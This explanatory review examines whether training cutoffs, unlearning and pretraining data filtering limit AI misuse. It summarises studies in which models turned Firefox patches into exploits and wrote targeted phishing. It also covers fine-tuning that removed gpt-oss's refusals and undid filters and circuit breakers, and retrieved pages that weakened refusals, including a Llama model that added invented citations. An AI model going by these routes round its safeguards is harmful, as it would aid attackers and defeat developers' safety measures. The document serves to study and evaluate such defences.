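Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser, which hundreds of millions of people use, before it ships the fixes to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into attacks on six recent versions of the browser. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who merely loaded a malicious web page. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per version.

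According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, GLM 5.3 received Mozilla's browser, a few simple tools and all public information up to the release day. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then worked alone. Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones concerned security.

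The model attacked versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Z.ai had released the model in August, so the fixes were almost certainly newer than its training data. A training cutoff should protect best when an attack needs facts this recent, but it stopped none of the six attacks. Anyone can read Mozilla's code and run an open-weight model on it.

An attacker may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, when the developer knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Maintainers of open-source software usually keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, but a full description is much easier to keep secret than a rumour. This is one developer's experience with one flaw, but it fits the other results. As models improve, they need less current information,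 and a user can supply it more easily.

Attackers also see the value of patches. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. Building such a tool makes sense only if new patches still save attackers effort, though its existence does not show how often it works.

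The objection from 2026 is about half right. An attacker who will accept any flaw in any widely used program can now have a model look for one. Someone who wants to attack one particular program at low cost is still better off working from a recent patch. A training cutoff does little against either attacker, because the first does not need current facts and the second can download the patch. AI discovery also gives attackers more current facts to use, since each flaw that a maker fixes becomes a one-day flaw for everyone who has not installed the patch.

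### Facts about particular people

Fraud aimed at one person depends on facts about that person, such as their employer, a current project or a colleague's name. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, tested how much web access helps a model find and use such facts. It used three commercial models from mid-2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Each model worked first without web tools, then with a search tool that returned short extracts from Google's results, then with a navigation tool that could also open pages and follow links.

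The first task was to collect personal details. Given the names of ten leading universities, the models had to list computer science professors and find their email addresses, phone numbers, offices and personal web pages. Gemini refused, with or without web tools. For the other two models, Kim and colleagues counted the correct entries for each of the five types of detail, including names, and averaged the counts. Without web tools, one model averaged about 175 and the other about 348. With navigation, GPT-4o averaged 497 and Claude 536. GPT-4o found correct email addresses for 95.9 percent of the 570 professors it identified, and correct phone numbers for 71.4 percent.

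The second task was to write a social media post in the name of one of 50 professors, supporting a claim the researchers chose. The third was to start with only a person's email address and write them a phishing email, a message meant to trick its recipient into clicking a malicious link. Sixty volunteers read phishing emails written for them personally and said in a survey what they would do. The table shows the share of posts that a panel of AI models judged authentic and the share of volunteers who said they would click.

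| Task | Model | No web tools | Search | Search and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post recommending AI research | GPT-4o | 75.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Post calling language models highly secure against misuse | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
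| Phishing email | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 20.0% | Not in main study |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.7% | 26.7% | Not in main study |

Web access helped most with the less believable claim. Almost any computer scientist might recommend AI research, so a generic post doing so passed as authentic most of the time even without web access. Human reviewers agreed with the AI panel's verdicts on authenticity in more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, but neither the reviewers nor the panel had genuine posts by the professors for comparison.

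The results for phishing are weaker. Search doubled the click rate for GPT-4o, but only from six volunteers to 12. For Claude the difference was three people, which could easily be chance. The paper's best-known figure, 46.67 percent, comes from a version of the email in which Claude used search and the apparent sender worked at a different organisation from the recipient. The abstract calls this an increase in clicks, but the results section gives it as the click rate. There was no version of that email without search, so the figure does not show what search added.

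All three tasks were fast and cheap with the search tool. Collecting one person's details took 9.1 seconds and cost 2.2 cents on average. An impersonation post cost at most 3 cents, and a phishing email cost less than 4 cents. At these prices, an attacker could research each of 10,000 recipients separately for under $400. Previously, many of them would have received the same message.

### Why a later cutoff would not supply them

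The training cutoff explains only part of the gap between the models with and without web tools. Most of what a model lacks about a private person would be missing from its weights whatever the cutoff date, because models learn particular facts mainly from repetition. A well-known professor's name appears many times in the training data, in papers, conference programmes and news stories, but a student may be named only on one laboratory's web page, which the data may include once or not at all. Phone numbers are even harder to learn because a model can't work them out from the rest of the text.

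Two of Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without web tools, Claude named 795 professors correctly, more than the 612 it found with navigation, though it also produced 589 wrong names. Its weights evidently contain a good deal of information about prominent people. When the researchers then asked for the students in the laboratories of 50 of the professors, almost none of the names were right without web tools, while GPT-4o with navigation produced lists that were about 99 percent correct and 99 percent complete. Doctoral students stay for several years, so many of these names had probably been online well before the models' cutoffs, but the models had not retained them.

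A newer model knows hardly more about a private person than an older one does, so a later training cutoff leaves most of the protection of obscurity in place. A browsing tool removes that protection in seconds if the information is online, but often it is not. Up to 40.7 percent of the volunteers who worked outside universities said that nothing in an email written with search matched their own details. The figure was never above 12.1 percent for academic researchers, whose institutions publish staff pages.

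The training cutoff matters more for people who already appear in a model's training data. The data may include the name of a company's finance director but not the fact that she left last month. An email in her name would not fool anyone who had heard the news, and a single search would correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues did not separate old facts from new ones, so their results cannot show how much of the benefit of search comes from updates like this.

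### Breaking events

A cutoff keeps recent news out of a model's stored knowledge, but news is the easiest kind of fact for a user to supply. Someone planning a scam or influence campaign around an event already knows about it and can describe it or paste in an article. When ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro, a propagandist could have corrected it in the next message.

Search therefore adds less here than it does for a stranger's biography, unless the attacker wants to automate the work. An agent can look up what is happening in each recipient's city or profession, which an operator sending thousands of messages cannot do by hand. The phishing agents that Kim and colleagues built first looked up the current date, so that the message would suit the time of year, and then searched for information about the recipient.

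Kim and colleagues did not test messages about breaking news, and their impersonation posts supported general claims about AI, so their figures don't measure how much a topical reference adds to a scam or to propaganda. Real campaigns are hard to use as evidence on this point, because a message that mentions this morning's news looks the same whether a model found the story or the operator typed it in. Investigators would need the operator's prompts or the model's search logs to tell which happened.

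## Removing knowledge from training data, and supplying it again in the prompt

Some developers filter training data for safety, removing most of the text on one subject, old and new. A training cutoff leaves the older background in place, so filtering is a stronger test of whether missing knowledge prevents misuse once a model can read documents. A model with a June cutoff that receives an October security advisory already knows what a server is, how similar flaws worked and what nearly every word in the advisory means. A model trained without papers on dangerous viruses has little background for understanding such a paper. If documents in the prompt restore the filtered model's ability, there is no reason to expect a cutoff to offer more protection.

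### Why perfect forgetting is not enough

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model, cannot by itself control how people use the model. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. When a person withdraws their data, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on those data. The paper calls this exact unlearning, and no method can remove knowledge more completely. But a developer who wants to stop a model from helping with weapons cares about what the model can do, wherever the knowledge comes from.

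Let M be the original model, X̂ the forbidden material and M̂ the model after perfect unlearning. Their claim is

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, the second model handles the forbidden material about as well as the first. The paper calls this "ununlearning" and defines it to include knowledge the model never learned, so the term also covers a disclosure published after the training cutoff.

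Their example is a model that has learned six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose tigers are a forbidden topic and the developer removes all knowledge of them. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because they are also used to identify other animals. A user can restore the missing concept in one sentence by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the concept "striped", which would make the model worse at identifying zebras. The same conflict arises for a developer who wants a model that can write school chemistry essays but has no knowledge of bombs.

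Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen a model's inputs and outputs. They expect this screening to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context and a user can split a forbidden question into harmless parts. A refusal can also help an attacker by confirming that a recipe is worth pursuing.

They support this argument with a toy example and no measurements. A tiger can be defined in one sentence, but a laboratory technique may take many papers to explain, and they concede that models cannot perfectly solve some tasks from descriptions alone. The user also has to know the definition or have a tool that finds it. A model may sometimes not need to be given the definition at all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless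 text that passes a filter.

### A model trained without the topic

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on models they trained from scratch. They filtered the training data in up to three steps to remove biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need.

1. A language model read some 15,000 papers on the topic and picked out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The final list had about 6,000 terms.
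2. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90 percent of the total.
3. The strictest version of the filter removed all the remaining documents. A milder version passed them to a small classifier, which the group had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, and removed only those that the classifier flagged.

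Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing cost of training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The main stage used 500 billion tokens from the web, and the final stage used 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialist text. The strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage and 9.36 percent in the final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96 percent. Most of the removed text was probably harmless, because a version with a much less cautious classifier removed only 0.94 percent of the main-stage documents.

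The group tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four answers to each question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so the group dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a cloze version, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it all four together. Guessing scores 25 percent on either version. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

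| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

On the cloze version, every filtered model scored close to chance. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge, although it also removed a lot of harmless text. The group also added documents containing false biology to the training data, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject.

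Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which they call a 33 percent reduction. Because guessing scores 25 percent, they count only the part of each score above that level:

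(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about 33 percent of the above-chance score, which means the filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could easily be several percentage points above or below 33 percent. By the same formula, the filters of O'Brien and colleagues removed 35 to 50 percent of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice version and at least 84 percent on the cloze version.

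Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. They compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the job scored 0.94. The small classifier alone produced the 33 percent reduction, but when they used both in sequence, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real training data.

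Filtering is attractive for open-weight models because it is hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on the kind of papers that the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still scored below the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. But the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips, which the group concedes is not much. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

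A later study, *DETER* (2026), found filtering much easier to reverse. Its largest model trained without medical text needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The study's own method includes pretraining steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010 percent of its pretraining data. These figures measure how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to difficult questions, and a model may learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts.

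Developers of biological models use filtering too. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and the difficulty of judging harm without context.

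### The same questions with the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then tested what happens when a filtered model receives the missing information. They took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the filtered topic and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, and hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once closed-book, with only the questions, and once open-book, with the abstracts as well.

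The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it was given them. In their blog post on the study, O'Brien and colleagues describe the open-book version as "RAG with perfect retrieval", because the model always received the right document and nothing misleading. They suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine a document with its own background knowledge.

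The test was easy by design. A filtered model could find the answer stated in a short passage about a subject it had hardly trained on, without having to search, choose between conflicting papers or apply a technique to a new problem. Someone who needs help over months of laboratory work might still notice the model's missing background. However, these were small models without training to follow instructions, and the strongest models of 2026 are much better at reading comprehension. The result is good evidence that filtering does not stop a model from using a document, but weak evidence about how far many documents can replace years of study.

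A model with a training cutoff has an easier task than the filtered models, because it often needs only one short text. GPT-4, for example, exploited most of the software flaws newer than its cutoff when given only short descriptions of them.

Circuit breaking can stop a model from using a document. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. O'Brien and colleagues attached small sets of extra weights at six layers and trained them with two goals. For harmless text, the activations had to stay as they were. For harmful text, the new activations r′ had to be at right angles to the original ones r:

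r · r′ = 0

Circuit breaking is meant to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful content so that later layers cannot use it. It can therefore work whether the content comes from the model's weights or from the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to answer the biology questions correctly even when the prompt included the abstracts. When an attacker put 16 solved example questions in the prompt, the scores of models with filtering alone rose, but models that also had circuit breaking resisted this attack better.

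However, circuit breaking is easy to remove. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid it. When the group first trained the models further on biology papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences held, alone or in combination. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, so circuit breaking is more useful for a closed-weight one.

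A model that cannot process the subject also cannot help legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who needs help with the same paper as an attacker. For closed-weight models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of filtering's weakness. The developer would filter the training data, leave the model able to read about the topic, and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents. This can work only for documents that other users cannot find elsewhere and paste into the prompt.

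### More precise removal

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents can remove one sentence about salmonella from an article on growing vegetables without soil only by discarding the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant words. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

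They first labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as "references to health and medical information". They then trained a small classifier to label the rest. In one version of the method, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words.

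In the version with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with little loss in other subjects. Asked to explain a medical condition, one model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Restoring the medical knowledge through further training took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

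Rathi and Radford do not report a test with documents in the prompt. They cite the open-book result of O'Brien and colleagues as a reason not to rely on filtering alone, and warn that larger models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples from a search tool. They would still filter the training data of such models, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a classifier more text to inspect.

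Their results hint that very thorough removal could also weaken a model's ability to understand text about the missing subject. The filtered models were bad at predicting the next word of medical articles, even with the earlier part of the article in the prompt. They also tended to misuse medical terms that appeared in the question. This may be a limitation of small models, since the larger models of O'Brien and colleagues could read about their missing subject well. But O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents, chosen mainly by keyword, and some of the subject must have remained in the rest. An open-book test of a large model with token-level filtering would help to separate the two explanations.

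Filtering has another drawback for a developer who wants to serve vaccine researchers as well as the public, because each version of the model needs its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get several versions from one run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

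h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the general part, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the general part learns only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Most of the virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete or switch off. Roland and colleagues made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. These four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The group compared five versions of the model. Making them took five training runs with filtering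 and one with GRAM.

GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data. They compared the two methods by measuring how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the removed subject equally well. The figure was 85 percent for filtering and 60 percent for GRAM, where a lower figure means more complete removal. GRAM still left a good deal of ability in this test, partly because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject. In their blog post, they add that larger models fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size but are still better at the removed subjects than smaller models.

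No one has reported testing GRAM with documents in the prompt either. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they have not yet studied GRAM models trained to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model. Deleting the virology module leaves the general part of the model, which has learned to read by training on billions of tokens of other text. If such a model behaves like the filtered models in the open-book test, a developer who switches the module off for most users would also have to control which virology papers those users can retrieve or paste into the prompt.

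### Half the biology data, and a browser

Developers often do not publish how much data they removed, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, so outsiders can rarely judge how heavily a commercial model's training data was filtered. OpenAI did give some detail about gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered out hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

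Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of halving the data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two scored about the same on biology, and they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect. This comparison is less controlled than the one by O'Brien and colleagues, whose models differed only in their training data. The result is still plausible, because a fact that appears in 20 documents will appear in about ten after a developer discards half of them.

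Wallace and colleagues then estimated how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and over a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it on biology problems while it used a web browser, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. They focused on browsing because OpenAI had earlier found that it substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk.

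They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. The zero therefore didn't reflect a lack of knowledge, even though OpenAI had filtered and reduced the biology training data.

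On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well on average as o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. With browsing, it scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. This comparison does not show how much browsing raised either model's score. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

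The biology scores may understate how much a browser helps with simple look-ups. In one of the tests on laboratory procedures, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites where the model could have found the answers. For another, experts wrote out procedures from their own work that are not available online. These choices make the tests better measures of skill, but they exclude the help an attacker could get by looking up a published answer.

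The browser hardly helped in the cybersecurity tests. These were mainly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74 percent of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent. More often, it failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues had blocked every site they could find with solutions, and puzzles like these usually contain what the solver needs. An attack on a newly disclosed flaw is different, because the model can learn where to look from a published description or patch.

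## How retrieval weakens refusals

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing before they measured what it could do with a browser, but most people use models that still refuse dangerous requests. Several studies have found that these models refuse less often when they can retrieve documents, even harmless ones.

Retrieval can therefore help with misuse in two ways. It supplies facts that a model lacks, and it can lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise decline. The probability that a model gives correct help with a harmful request is

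P(correct help) = P(it answers) × P(it is correct, if it answers)

Retrieving a security advisory newer than the training cutoff can give a model information it lacked. Retrieval can also weaken refusals, which makes the model more likely to share information it already had. Suppose a model learned a dangerous fact from an old textbook and normally refuses to state it. If a retrieved page makes a refusal less likely, the user may get that fact even though the page doesn't contain it. This effect matters most for misuse such as making known chemical weapons, where a training cutoff gives almost no protection.

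### Unsafe answers from safe pages

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For retrieval, a keyword search of English Wikipedia returned the five paragraphs that best matched each question, and the model had to answer from those alone. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

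Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions without retrieval and 9.2 percent with it. An and colleagues used two models to check the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and found an unsafe one for only 5.3 percent of the questions. When all five paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 percent of the time, so dangerous content in Wikipedia does not explain most of the increase. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the eleven models.

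| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The last column reflects more than the effect of unsafe documents, because most of those documents concerned malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was already least safe without retrieval. The middle column is better evidence that retrieval weakens refusals, because the documents there contained no dangerous answer to copy. Nobody had tampered with them either, so this effect is separate from attacks that plant instructions on web pages to take over an agent.

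Retrieval barely changed how often some models refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept refusing with retrieval, and Zephyr-Beta rarely refused even without it. Gemma-7B also changed little, but An and colleagues found that this was because it was bad at using documents. It refused to answer 22 percent of a set of harmless questions, although the answers were in the paragraphs it received.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, then with access to Wikipedia, then with access to the open web. In the retrieval tests, the models could decide when to search. The researchers repeated these tests with a safety prompt, which told the model to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows how often the models refused tasks from SafeArena,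 a collection of 250 harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation and committing cybercrime.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia with safety prompt | Open web | Open web with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 70% | 57% | 55% |
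| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 70% | 57% | 73% |
| Average | 84% | 63% | 72% | 61% | 70% |

Nearly all of the drop in safety in these results came with access to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens. Access to the open web lowered the average by only two more points, and the margins of error for single results are 6 to 12 points.

The researchers also tested copies of the open-weight models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. On SafeArena, the edited Llama refused 58 percent of the tasks without retrieval. The unedited Llama refused 62 percent with web access, so for this model, web access reduced refusals almost as much as editing the weights did.

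A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful answer. On XSTest, another set of unsafe prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98 to 88 percent with web access, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. On SafeArena, where its refusal rate fell by 20 points, the score fell further, from 4.71 to 4.18.

### Separating new facts from weaker refusals

When unsafe answers become more common, the cause could be new facts, weaker refusals or both. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) built a test to separate these causes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, then gave 346 of them to five small open-weight models. Each model received every question under four conditions.

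1. With no documents, it had only its stored knowledge.
2. With the answer supplied, it received an article that contained all or part of the answer.
3. With on-topic pages, it usually received three articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer.
4. With random pages, it usually received three harmless articles on unrelated subjects, such as birds or gardens.

If retrieval only supplies facts, the models should give more correct answers in the second condition and no other. If a related page also weakens refusals, they should give more correct answers in the third as well, because they would state what they already know. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each answer with a reference answer and agreed with human reviewers in at least 95 percent of the cases they checked. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

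| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | On-topic pages | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Supplying the answer had by far the largest effect, roughly tripling accuracy for Gemma and raising it more than sixfold for Llama. On-topic pages lowered accuracy for three models and raised it by about two points for the other two.

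A model that refuses a question can't answer it correctly, so comparing scores on harmful and harmless questions gives a rough estimate of how many answers refusals prevented. When the same five models received a document containing the answer to a harmless question, they answered correctly 82 to 92 percent of the time. Llama and Phi answered only about 41 percent of the harmful questions correctly, so their refusals probably prevented around half of the answers. Qwen and Ministral did at least as well on the harmful questions as on the harmless ones, which suggests that their refusals prevented very few. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, which would affect these estimates.

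The results for on-topic pages probably understate how much such pages weaken refusals, because the models were told to answer from their own knowledge when they had no documents, but to use only the documents when they had them. A model that followed the second instruction would leave out anything else it knew, so Gemma's fall from 25.7 to 8.7 percent may be weak evidence of how willing it was to help.

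The reasons the models gave for refusing support this reading. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of information, which disappear once someone supplies the right document. Refusals for lack of information were more common with on-topic pages than with no documents, and most common with random pages. Without documents, for example, Phi declined to describe a method for causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. Given pages about gardening, it answered that the documents did not mention the subject.

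The researchers also counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three classifiers labeled it harmful. Qwen gave more harmful answers with on-topic pages than with no documents. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, it wrote that the documents lacked the information and then answered anyway, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Phi's rate of harmful answers rose slightly from a low level, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. The classifiers agreed only moderately in most comparisons, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence of a real effect.

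### Whether the page's content matters

Yu and colleagues argue that the decline in safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They gave Llama 3.2-3B a single Wikipedia document, then let it search in four rounds and retrieve up to ten documents each time. In a third version, they improved its search queries. In a separate test, this raised the share of the right documents it found from 17 to 50 percent. Refusals fell with the single document and changed little in the other two versions.

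This experiment varied how many documents the model retrieved and how accurately it searched, but it did not compare relevant pages with irrelevant ones. A page that lacks the required fact can still be about the right subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared relevant and irrelevant pages and found that random pages led to the fewest harmful answers.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, studied the content of the pages more closely. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. They graded each page by its stance, from arguing against the harmful act to providing exactly what was requested. Eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests under four conditions, which the researchers call AgentREVEAL. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a full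 refusal to 5 for full compliance.

| Condition | What happens | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The model receives only the request | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text is in the same message as the request | 2.47 |
| Agent | The model receives a link with the request, fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |
| DEFER | The model fetches the page first and receives the request in the next message | 2.44 |

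The share of answers that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7 percent in the control condition to 47.1 percent in the agent condition.

Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the score, a result Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. With these pages, the agent condition averaged 2.25, which is 25 percent above the control. That percentage understates the change because a full refusal scores 1, not 0. Measured from a full refusal, the average rose 56 percent, from 0.80 to 1.25. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable for five. Pages that provided the requested material raised the average further, to 2.91.

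In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to edit a Wikipedia article to accuse Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. After it fetched a fact-checking article that debunked the accusation, it wrote the passage and added citation numbers that did not come from the page.

The effect depended on the pages being relevant to the request. When the researchers replaced them with pages on unrelated subjects, the average in the agent condition fell to 1.72, slightly below the control. Some of the replacement pages were guides to a different crime, but they did not make the models more willing to help with the one in the request.

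Yu and colleagues are probably right that a few documents can make a model refuse less, even if the documents aren't especially accurate. An and colleagues also found that a single paragraph could be enough, although unsafe answers became more common as they added more. But the results with unrelated pages contradict the broader claim that content hardly matters.

### Why a related page has this effect

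The length of the prompt explains little of the effect on its own. It could contribute, because most safety training uses short prompts and a long one might take a model outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse. The random pages are evidence against this, but not conclusive, because they may have been shorter than the on-topic ones. In the one example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print in full, the random pages total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic pages about 33,900. However, the article with the answer had only about 9,200 characters, and articles of that kind produced the most harmful answers.

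Another explanation is that retrieval changes the task. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise lead a model to treat a request as a research job and pay less attention to whether it should help. An and colleagues similarly suspect that safety training does not prepare models for summarising sources.

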